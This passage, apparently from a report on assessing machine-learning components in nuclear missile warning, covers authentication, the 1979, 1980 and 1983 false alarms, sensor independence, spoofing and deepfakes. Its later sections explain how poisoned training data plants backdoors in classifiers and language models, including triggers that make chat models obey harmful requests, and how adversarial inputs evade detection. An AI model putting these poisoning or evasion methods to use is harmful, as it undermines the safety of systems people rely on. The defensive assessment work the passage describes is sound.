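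With a shared key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so an intruder at any receiving station could impersonate the satellite. Digital signatures avoid this by giving the sender a private key for signing messages and the receivers a public key they can use only to check them. Signatures take up more space, which matters on slow links.

A correct tag shows that the message came from someone with the key and has not changed since, but not that the message is true. If sunlight causes a false reading in the satellite's sensor, the satellite will still attach a valid tag to it. If an intruder controls the computer that adds the tags, every invented reading will get a valid tag too. The assessor should therefore find out where the system adds the tag and where it checks it, since the data are unprotected before the first point and after the second. A tag on the satellite's readings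 also does not cover the classifier's score. The score needs its own tag, which shows only that the classifier produced it.

### The exercise data of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, collected satellite and radar warnings at its center under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and sent the results to other command posts. On November 9, 1979, its displays falsely showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm in a memorandum to President Carter, and *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended that the president have a chance to read it.

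According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had scheduled a software test that simulated a third world war on an offline backup system. The simulated attack entered the live warning system, which automatically passed it on to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Authentication would not have stopped the false warning, because the messages did come from NORAD.

The Pentagon's command center and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could spot the error because they received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. Within sixty seconds, officers there noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and that the radars had detected no missiles, which could not have been true in a real attack. Brown wrote that officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

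Other accounts are less reassuring. In a later summary of declassified records, the National Security Archive wrote that NORAD had concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's timing. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had access to the military's own reports, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for. The accounts agree that the emergency command aircraft took off. It left without the president or the defense secretary, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and ten fighters also launched.

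Nobody found out exactly how the data had crossed over. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test center for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

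### Plausibility checks and the failed chip of June 1980

A plausibility check compares data with what could physically happen. If the classifier reports a rocket, the detection should change position, and its brightness should change in a recognizable way as the rocket climbs. A detection that stays in one place for ten minutes is probably a fire. The check can also compare readings with one another to find contradictions, such as the same missile appearing over two continents at once.

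Officers applied this kind of reasoning on June 3, 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes what happened. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any launches. Soon after the first warning, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The missiles then vanished from the screen. After a while, SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's showed missiles from submarines.

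Within minutes, every command post had decided that the data were wrong. The officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different data.

The cause was a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled the messages, and it replaced some zeros with twos at random. A line test that should have read 000 could therefore show 002 or 200 missiles.

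A tag would have helped if NORAD had calculated it before the message reached the faulty equipment, because the receivers would then have rejected the altered numbers. If the equipment had added the tag after changing the digits, the receivers would have accepted them.

The message format was also a design error, because one wrong digit could turn a test into an attack warning. NORAD removed the space for missile numbers from the test messages. It also added a checksum and a display of what it was sending. Before June 1980, its officers could not see their own outgoing warnings.

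AI may make plausibility checks faster and more detailed. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and looking for unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. In 2024, the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Such software should catch many natural errors. But an attacker with recordings of real launches could copy the features it checks, and a strict comparison might reject a new type of missile. Attackers could also use adversarial inputs, which exploit what a trained classifier has learned.

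### Independent kinds of sensor and the Soviet alarm of 1983

The American warning system has long checked data from its infrared satellites against data from radars, which detect the missile itself rather than its heat. Engineers call this dual phenomenology. A forest fire may produce an infrared signal similar to a launch, but it will not produce a radar track over the Arctic.

Radars can also misidentify real objects. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Authentication would not have prevented the error, because the reading was genuine and only the interpretation was wrong.

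*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellite system falsely reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, it had misidentified reflected sunlight as rocket flames. Soviet forces had recently shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad.

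Petrov decided that the alarm was false and later gave three reasons, reported by Physics Today: he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the satellites, and the ground radars, which would have detected missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. His first judgment rested on a plausibility check, and an independent type of sensor later supported it. The evidence is thinner than for the American alarms because much of it comes from Petrov's recollections.

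Stanislav Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles was sensible, but it would also have led him to dismiss a small one. It would not have helped him recognize a false warning of a large attack, such as the simulated one that NORAD's computers displayed as real in 1979.

Independent sensors help only if their data also travel separately. In 1980, the satellites and one type of radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results. For land-based missiles, the other command posts could therefore check NORAD's figures against satellite data but not against a direct radar feed. A wiring diagram would show this dependence on NORAD, which would not appear in a list of sensors.

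In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect American warning systems to use AI to combine data from several sensors, reduce false alarms and confirm threats sooner. They base this on official statements and research, not on a confirmed system. If one program combines satellite and radar data, an error in that program could give officers a convincing but false picture, so they should still be able to see each sensor's data separately.

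### How much a second alarm adds

A small calculation with invented figures shows why independence matters so much. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in ten million, or roughly one attack every 1,100 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack.

An alarm could mean either of two things:

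- There is an attack and the sensor detects it: 0.0000001 × 0.99 = 0.000000099.
- There is no attack and the sensor gives a false alarm: about 0.0001.

The chance that the alarm is real is the probability of a true alarm divided by the combined probability of true and false alarms, or about 0.1 percent. Although the sensor rarely errs, false alarms are about a thousand times more common than attacks.

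The effect of a second sensor is easier to calculate using odds. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. The odds start at one to ten million. After one alarm they are about one to 1,010, and after two they are 9.8 to one, a 91 percent chance of attack.

| Situation | Evidence | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | One alarm | 0.1% |
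| Ordinary hour | Two independent alarms | 91% |
| Ordinary hour | Two alarms, if any false source feeds both sensors | 0.1% |
| Crisis | One alarm | 91% |
| Crisis | One alarm, while an independent working sensor shows nothing | 9% |

If one false source feeds both sensors, the second alarm adds no evidence, because it would have appeared anyway. Even slight dependence between the sensors makes two alarms much less reliable. If one in every 100 false alarms on the first sensor has a cause that also sets off the second, the chance of a real attack after two alarms falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. Such a link would be hard to find in testing, because two sensors with these error rates would rarely give false alarms in the same hour.

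In a crisis, one alarm can be as persuasive as two in peacetime. If officials think the chance of an attack in the next hour is one in 1,000, a single alarm raises it to about 91 percent, even though the sensor is no more accurate than in peacetime. A second sensor that shows nothing brings the figure down to about 9 percent, if officers know it is working. This is why it mattered in 1979 that the satellites, which showed nothing, were operating normally.

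Real warning systems have produced frequent alarms. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days. Four alarms led to a higher-level threat assessment conference, or one every four and a half months, which is about three times the false-alarm rate in the example. No alarm ever led to the highest level of conference, which includes the president.

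### Human confirmation

People can notice errors that no designer wrote a rule for. They can also check with someone else, as SAC's officers did when they telephoned NORAD. But a second opinion helps only if it is based on different data. Two officers looking at the same false display will probably agree, especially if they have learned to trust the machine.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, once got a call at three in the morning from his military aide, William Odom, who said that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm it, and Odom called back with a figure of 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Brzezinski's caution left time to check the warning, and data from the other sensors showed that it was false.

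This story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, and it is unclear which alarm it describes. In 2012, the National Security Archive dated it to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball dates it to June 1980, which better fits the hour of the call.

Procedures can also continue after people have found the error. On June 3, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident. Because the conference had begun, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

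Assessments of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" ruled out any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan later objected that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if tensions had been higher. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

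The senators were right that starting a bomber's engines was still many steps away from ordering an attack. Sagan's objection still holds, because the same people with the same data could reasonably have reached a different conclusion in a crisis. As the probability example shows, they should give a single alarm little credence on a quiet night but a great deal when war already seems likely.

### What faults can teach about spoofing

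The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were all caused by faults. They show that the checks can catch accidental errors, which is easier than catching a deception designed to get past them.

The failed chip produced different numbers at different command posts, whereas a spoofer would send the same numbers to all of them. The simulated attack of 1979 is more like spoofing, because someone had written it to look realistic. It passed the quickest plausibility check, since NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize it as false. Direct sensor data exposed it only because the false data had not entered those paths too. A capable attacker would study the direct sensor paths and the one the false data used, then try to corrupt both, or jam one and spoof the other.

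A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime is also a poor guide to spoofing. If the crisis example also includes a one in 1,000 chance that someone will stage a false alarm in the next hour, a single alarm means a 47 percent chance of attack instead of 91 percent. If the spoofer can deceive both sensors, a second alarm raises the figure only to about 50 percent. Nobody can measure the chance of a staged alarm, so officers should treat any precise percentage with suspicion.

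Spoofing could also hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the false data on June 3, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy might send obvious false alarms until officers stopped trusting the sensors, and then attack. None of the three alarms tested this scenario. The classifier should therefore keep reporting new detections after officers have rejected an earlier one, and officers should judge each one afresh.

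### False navigation signals

A jammed satellite-navigation receiver stops giving a position, while a spoofed one gives a wrong position and may show no sign of trouble. The spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates its position and time from them.

Spoofing has become common in civil aviation, and IATA's figures show reports of it rising much faster than reports of jamming. Because the figures rely on crew reports, they leave out any spoofing that crews didn't notice.

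American long-range missiles navigate mainly with instruments that measure their own motion, so a false GPS signal would not steer them off course. The greater danger is that spoofing could give warning systems the wrong time. A missile travelling at 7 km a second covers 70 km in ten seconds. If one sensor's clock is ten seconds wrong, officers may be unable to match that sensor's track with another's, or may mistake one missile for two. If both sensors get their time from GPS, a spoofer who can reach both receivers can corrupt both sets of data.

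A good local clock can help check whether GPS time is plausible. With the drift assumed earlier for the frequency-hopping link, the clock should differ from GPS time by at most 86 millionths of a second after a day. A larger difference means that something is wrong. A patient spoofer could stay just below this limit each day and shift the time by about 2.6 thousandths of a second in a month. The missile would move only 18 meters in 2.6 thousandths of a second, so the sensors' tracks would still match, but the frequency-hopping link would be more than two hops out of step and would fail.

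In July 2025, the European Union began an operational service that authenticates civilian navigation data from its Galileo satellites. Each satellite sends a tag with its data and reveals the key only later, when it is too late to forge that tag. This lets receivers detect invented data, but it does not fully protect them against someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay, because the tags remain valid while the receiver calculates the wrong time.

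### Fabricated audio and video

AI programs can imitate a known person's voice or face well enough to fool people who are not expecting it. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior American officials in AI-generated voice messages. Two months later, the State Department told its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers. During the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, a doctored video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. None of these fakes is known to have influenced a nuclear decision.

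Some people fear that a future fake video could mislead a leader who has only minutes to judge a warning, because the leader will also consider what else seems to be happening. A convincing video of an enemy president announcing an attack might raise the leader's estimate of the danger from one in ten million to one in 1,000. In the probability example, this would raise the probability that a single alarm is real from 0.1 percent to 91 percent. The person who made the video would not need access to any military network.

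The usual reply is that warning satellites and radars report over military circuits, so a video on the internet cannot create a detection. Crews also check codes before accepting an order, so a perfect imitation of the president's voice would not be enough to launch a missile.

This reply is convincing for the sensors and the crews, but less so for leaders. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter about its "tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been told. Those reports were misleading, because officials had concealed how far up the warning had gone. Partly false public information had therefore shaped Brezhnev's view of Carter's control over American nuclear forces. But his response was a diplomatic complaint, sent five days after the alarm.

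Timing also limits the danger. A fake video would matter most if a false alarm occurred before anyone disproved the video. If false alarms occur once every 10,000 hours on average, the chance of one occurring by accident within a day is about 0.24 percent. An enemy who could also spoof a sensor could trigger the false alarm deliberately. Combining the two would be much more worrying than a video alone, but also much harder.

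Officers can reduce the effect of fake information by reporting what the sensors show separately from how likely they think an attack is. If a leader then learns that a video was fake, the sensor report does not need rewriting. Officers should also never confirm a warning by voice alone. An officer who receives an unexpected call should call back on a known line and ask for a code.

### Running the test

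The assessor should introduce false data at each point along the classifier's path and record which check stops it. The tests should include a changed digit, an old message sent again, an invented satellite and a realistic attack written by a red team that knows the plausibility rules. When a check catches the false data, the testers should switch off that check and repeat the test. Otherwise they will not learn whether the checks behind it work.

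Testers should send the same false event to both sensors, then mix false detections with simulated real ones. They need to measure how long officers take to reach the right answer, since twenty minutes may be too long.

Every check can also reject a real launch. If four checks each reject one real launch in 100, and their errors are independent, together they reject almost 4 percent. Testers should run recordings of genuine launches through all the checks together and compare the share rejected with the standard's limit for missed launches. The recordings should include launches from unusual places and of unfamiliar missiles, which strict checks are most likely to reject.

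These tests should run on a separate copy of the system. The test data should carry tags made with a test key, and live displays should reject data with those tags, so that test data sent from the wrong computer cannot cause another false alarm like the one in November 1979. NORAD did not yet have its separate test center in June 1980. Three days after a failed chip produced a false attack warning, NORAD engineers ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and SAC again ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

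## Checking the training data and inputs of machine-learning components

The example classifier can misjudge even genuine, timely readings because of a problem introduced years earlier, during its training. Checks on live data cannot catch this, so the assessor also has to examine the training data and test how the finished classifier handles inputs designed to fool it.

Programs with hand-written rules have no training data to corrupt. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile early-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify launches and pass the results to people for validation. Corrupted training data is therefore mainly a danger for components still being planned or built. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave data poisoning and adversarial inputs as reasons why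 machine learning was not mature enough for nuclear operations without human control. They also noted that rule-based programs often do badly in situations their programmers did not foresee, so keeping the old programs also has drawbacks.

### How a few altered examples teach a hidden rule

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to overlook certain launches. He chooses a trigger, which can be any feature of the readings that launches almost never show. Then he adds a hundred examples to the training set, each a launch with this feature, labeled "other heat source". The program still learns to recognize ordinary launches from most of the examples. Because almost nothing else in the data has the trigger, it can also learn the exception in the poisoned examples, which researchers call a backdoor, without getting other detections wrong.

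Ordinary tests won't reveal the poisoning. A test set of genuine detections contains no trigger, so the poisoned classifier scores as well as a clean one. The usual practice of setting aside part of the training set for testing doesn't help either. If the developers set aside 100,000 of a million examples, about ten of the poisoned ones will be among them, but with the attacker's labels. The classifier's wrong answers will match those labels and count as correct.

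Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in an early experiment with language models, described in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They trained models to misjudge text that contained a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", without changing the models' accuracy on ordinary tests. They used 100 poisoned examples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), and the larger models were easier to poison.

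### The NIST taxonomy

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary for these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts them by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, control and knowledge. It treats programs that predict or classify separately from those that generate text or pictures. The example classifier is in the first group. The NIST publication counts infrared images as image data, the kind for which researchers first devised backdoors.

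| NIST's category | What the attacker has to control | What the classifier then does |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Errs so often that officers stop using it |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | Misjudges a few detections the attacker chose in advance |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later the input | Misjudges any detection with the trigger |
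| Model poisoning | The trained program itself | Makes whatever errors the attacker built in |
| Evasion (adversarial inputs) | The input only | Misjudges a detection the attacker has altered |

Availability poisoning is the oldest kind of data poisoning and the easiest to notice. In 2008, researchers showed that spam filled with words from legitimate mail could train a spam filter to reject legitimate mail. This attack visibly lowers the filter's measured accuracy. Targeted poisoning leaves accuracy almost unchanged, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

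Backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input. The attacker must reach the training set years in advance and then show the satellite the trigger on the right day, which is harder than it first appears. A state that builds missiles may find the second step easier than the first, because it controls what its own launches look like.

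Such a state also supplies training examples without breaking into anything. Each time it tests a missile, satellites record the launch and analysts label it correctly. If the state always flies its tests differently from how it would fly missiles in a war, the classifier learns only the test pattern. This is close to what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker influences the examples but not their labels. Inspectors checking the files and labels will find nothing wrong, because the files are authentic and the labels are correct.

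### Adversarial inputs

An attacker who uses adversarial inputs does not need access to training. The attacker takes a detection that the trained classifier would label correctly and alters it just enough to change the label.

Small changes to many inputs can be enough to change a classifier's output. Suppose a simplified classifier adds up 1,000 readings, each multiplied by either +0.01 or −0.01, and compares the total with a threshold. Random noise of one unit in every reading mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.3. An attacker who knows the sign of each multiplier can shift every reading by one unit in whichever direction helps him, which moves the total by 10. A test with random noise would therefore understate the attacker's effect by a factor of about thirty.

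Stealing the program is the surest way to learn the signs, but Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers who can only submit inputs and see the answers often succeed with fewer than 1,000 attempts. Others train a substitute program and test the changes on it, since inputs that fool one program often fool another. The standard for the classifier already requires its threshold and training data to be kept secret. It should also limit who can submit inputs to the classifier and see the scores, though secrecy will not stop an enemy who builds a good substitute.

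It is unclear how well these attacks would work against an infrared warning satellite. An attacker who hasn't broken into the data path can't edit individual readings and has to alter the heat source itself. The change must still work at different distances and viewing angles and in different weather. Researchers have managed this on a small scale by putting stickers on road signs and by printing spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, but attackers have much less freedom to alter a rocket engine. They may not bother with anything so elaborate. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The assessor should therefore test crude disguises before sophisticated ones.

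Three defences have held up comparatively well. Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training set. This usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It can guarantee that changes below a certain size won't alter the result, but often only for some inputs. Formal verification can prove a similar guarantee, but it requires a great deal of computation for large networks.

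Many other defences have failed. One team got around 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another defeated 13 defences, often because their developers had tested them only against weaker attacks. An assessor should ask who tried to break the classifier's defence and whether they knew how it worked. If only the developers tried, using older attacks, their result is weak evidence that the defence would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

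### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) concluded that an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of a language model's training text could give it specific behaviors. On that measure, large models look fairly safe, because an attacker would have to control a very large amount of text to reach 0.1 percent.

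Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or some 260 billion tokens for the largest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

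Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase ended above 200 in models of every size tested.

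For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Reaching Zhang's 0.1 percent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of their share of the training data. In the second, the team fine-tuned two finished chat models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

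The study has limits that matter here. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and more complicated behaviors may need more poisoned examples. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors they planted in pretraining survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Most importantly, they studied text, so their figures do not establish how many poisoned infrared detections it would take to corrupt the example classifier. The number could be higher or lower than 250.

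Outsiders also can't add files to a classified archive of satellite data the way they can publish web pages that a language model is later trained on. An attacker would have to go through a contractor, a labelling tool or some other part of the supply chain. The attacker could bypass the archive if developers who are short of infrared data adapt a general image model that someone else trained on public pictures. A backdoor in that model may remain after the adaptation, since researchers have designed backdoors to survive retraining of a network's last few layers.

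Assessors can use the study mainly to reject a developer's argument that poisoning isn't a concern because a million good examples would dilute a few hundred poisoned ones.

### Training for an attack that nobody has recorded

Most classifiers learn from recordings of what they have to recognize. No state has launched a nuclear missile attack, so no satellite has recorded one. Developers can use missile tests, space launches and conventional missiles fired in war, but these are few and differ from a nuclear attack. Tests usually involve one or two missiles from a known launch site, often with advance notice. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles within minutes, from places where no test has taken place, while the enemy jams and spoofs as many systems as possible. Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military training data as an obstacle to military AI in general.

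Developers fill this gap with simulated data. Suppose they have 20 years of real detections, which at the hypothetical rate used earlier makes 200,000, including 400 launches. If they add 800,000 simulated detections, half of them launches, 99.9 percent of the launches in the training data are simulated.

The people who build the launch simulator decide how long the engines burn, how clouds dim them and how much noise the sensor adds. They can get any of these wrong by accident. If the simulated noise is slightly too smooth, the classifier may learn to recognize smooth noise instead of rockets. It will then do very well on simulated launches and badly on real ones.

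The overall score can hide this. If the classifier catches every simulated launch but only half of the real ones, it still catches 99.95 percent of the combined set. The developers should report the two figures separately, and the assessor should base the decision mainly on the figure for real launches, even though 400 launches are too few to support a very strict claim. By the rule of three, catching all 400 would show only that the classifier misses fewer than about one in 130.

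A saboteur would find the simulator attractive for the same reason. He could alter one line of code and affect 400,000 examples instead of inserting a hundred false ones. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, warned that machine learning was more likely to enter through peripheral systems than through core nuclear command systems, whose security designers had greatly improved. Their examples included the simulators militaries use to plan and test strategies. A simulator that produces training data needs the same independent code review as the classifier, and people who know real launches should compare its output with recordings its builders have never seen.

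### What a random audit can find

The obvious way to look for poisoned examples is to inspect a random sample. Suppose 100 of the million training examples are poisoned and the assessor checks 10,000, or 1 percent. Each poisoned example has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the sample has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. For a 95 percent chance, the assessor has to check about 30,000, which agrees with the rule of three.

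That calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes a poisoned example on sight. The inspector may recognize a launch labeled "forest fire", but is less likely to recognize a poisoned example that is ambiguous. In a clean-label example, the label looks correct, so the inspector may see nothing wrong.

| How often the inspector recognizes a poisoned example | Chance of finding one by checking 10,000 | Number to check for a 95% chance |
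|---|---|---|
| Always | 63% | 30,000 |
| Half the time | 39% | 59,000 |
| One time in 10 | 10% | 295,000 |
| One time in 100 | 1% | Out of reach: checking all million gives 63% |

At ten seconds each, checking 30,000 examples would take one person about two working weeks, and checking 295,000 would take about five months. Inspectors also wrongly suspect some clean examples. If they do this with one clean example in 100, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 300 false suspicions along with the three poisoned examples it contains on average, and someone has to investigate them all.

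The audit takes more work as the data grow. If 100 examples are poisoned, the assessor has to check about 3 percent of the set whatever its size, which means 300,000 inspections for a set of ten million. The attacker would not have to do more work for a larger set if Souly and colleagues' finding carries over to classifiers. Automatic searches for suspicious examples have a similar problem, because Vassilev and colleagues say they work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data.

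An assessor can improve on purely random sampling by checking each part of the set differently. Two analysts can examine all 400 real launches in a day or two. For the simulated launches, reviewing the code that generated them is a better use of time than looking at thousands of the resulting images. The assessor can then randomly sample the rest, which are mostly fires and other ordinary heat sources.

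### Records, labels and retraining

The assessor should ask for a record of which satellite or simulator version produced each training example, who handled it and when. The developers calculate a digital fingerprint of each file when it arrives, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. They calculate it again just before training and compare the two. This catches tampering in storage, unless the intruder can also rewrite the list of fingerprints, but it won't catch an example that was already false on arrival. If the developers later discover false examples, a good record lets them remove everything from the same source and retrain without it.

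To guard against false labels, two analysts who can't see each other's answers should label each real detection, and a third should settle disagreements. If one of them deliberately mislabels 100 launches, the other will probably contradict nearly all of those labels. But honest analysts also disagree. If they did so on 2 percent of 200,000 detections, the 100 false labels would be hidden among about 4,000 honest disputes. The assessor should therefore look at disputes by analyst and by type of detection, since a saboteur's errors will probably be mostly of the same kind. Double labelling fails if both analysts use a tool that shows them the same doctored picture.

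A more ambitious check is to train several classifiers on separate data and compare their answers. If only one set was poisoned, the classifiers will disagree when the trigger appears. Some versions of this method provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the developers divide the million examples at random into 1,000 groups, train a small classifier on each, and let all 1,000 vote. A hundred poisoned examples can reach at most 100 groups. Even if all of those classifiers switch their votes to the runner-up, they can't overturn a lead of more than 200 votes.

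The guarantee reduces accuracy, and the reduction is unusually large for nuclear warning. With only 400 real launches to divide among 1,000 groups, about two-thirds of the classifiers would be trained without any. Dividing the data also does not protect against a faulty simulator, because its error would appear in every group as another common-cause failure.

All these checks have to be repeated for each new version, which the developers deliver twice a year. If they retrain on detections from the months in between, anyone who can influence those detections has another chance to poison the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this weakness in programs that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Owners often retrain these programs on recent data as the equipment ages, so an attacker can imitate faulty sensors while that data is being collected and cause the retrained program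 to classify a later attack as normal.

### Searching for a trigger

If the data look clean, the assessor can examine the finished classifier for a backdoor. In one method, a computer searches for the smallest change to a set of ordinary launches that makes the classifier dismiss nearly all of them. For a clean classifier, that change should be large. If a small one is enough, the search may have found the backdoor's trigger.

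This works best when the trigger has a fixed form and position, like a sticker in the corner of a photograph. Researchers have since built triggers that move around, spread across the whole image or vary with the input, and several defences fail against them. Another method trains a second program to tell poisoned classifiers from clean ones, but that program needs thousands of classifiers to learn from. Most of these tools were also developed for pictures. When researchers tried two data-cleaning methods on programs that detect malware, clean-label backdoors got through.

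There may be no complete solution. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, if the classifier always dismisses heat from one mountain, it may have learned to ignore a volcano, or an enemy may have poisoned the training data to produce that behavior. An analyst with a map can settle that case, but only if the search has identified the mountain. A search that finds nothing should raise the assessor's confidence a little, roughly as much as when a red team finds no flaw.

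If the search finds a backdoor, the developers can retrain the model on clean data. They should then test it with the trigger they found to check that the backdoor is gone. They should also consider that the search may have missed a second trigger.

### Tests outside expected conditions

Developers can hardly foresee every error, as the JASON scientists warned, so a test limited to the conditions developers expected is likely to miss some of the worst ones. In a 2017 study reported by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON nonetheless called AI of great importance to the Pentagon's missions.

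Developers can test a classifier on unfamiliar cases by withholding whole categories from training. If the real launches include 12 types of missile, they can train the classifier 12 times, leaving out a different type each time, and measure how well it recognizes the missing one. If it recognizes 99 percent of launches of familiar types but only 80 percent of unfamiliar ones, the lower figure better indicates how well it would recognize an enemy's new missile. The same method works for launch sites, seasons and satellites. It would also expose some shortcuts, such as relying on the locations of test ranges instead of what rockets look like.

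Testers should then add conditions that are missing from the recordings, such as a launch beside a large fire, a dozen launches at once, a partly damaged sensor, or reflected sunlight like that behind the Soviet alarm of 1983. The classifier does not have to be right about all of them, but it should give a low-confidence result or report that the detection is unfamiliar, because officers can deal with an uncertain result much better than with a wrong score of 0.97.

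These tests measure how the classifier performs on unusual inputs that the testers thought of. They are unlikely to include a trigger that an attacker chose because it is rare. They also rely on simulation for the largest attacks, so the testers should use a different simulator from the one that produced the training data.

### If the component reads reports

Some planned components would read text instead of sensor data. Mishra and Reiner say language programs could monitor diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. In 2018 Government Executive reported a concern raised at RAND workshops that commanders might decide to launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had been fed wrong information.

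Checking the training data is much harder for such a component. The owner will probably buy a large language model from a company and may never see the data it was trained on. Even with full access, inspecting that data would be impractical. If each document in the largest training set in the 250-document study had 1,000 tokens, a reader would have to check about three million documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At a minute each, that would take about 26 years of full-time work, and today's leading models are trained on far more text. Zhang and colleagues called manual checking virtually impossible. The assessor can realistically audit only the smaller set of examples that the owner uses for fine-tuning. That set deserves close attention because a modest number of poisoned examples also worked in fine-tuning.

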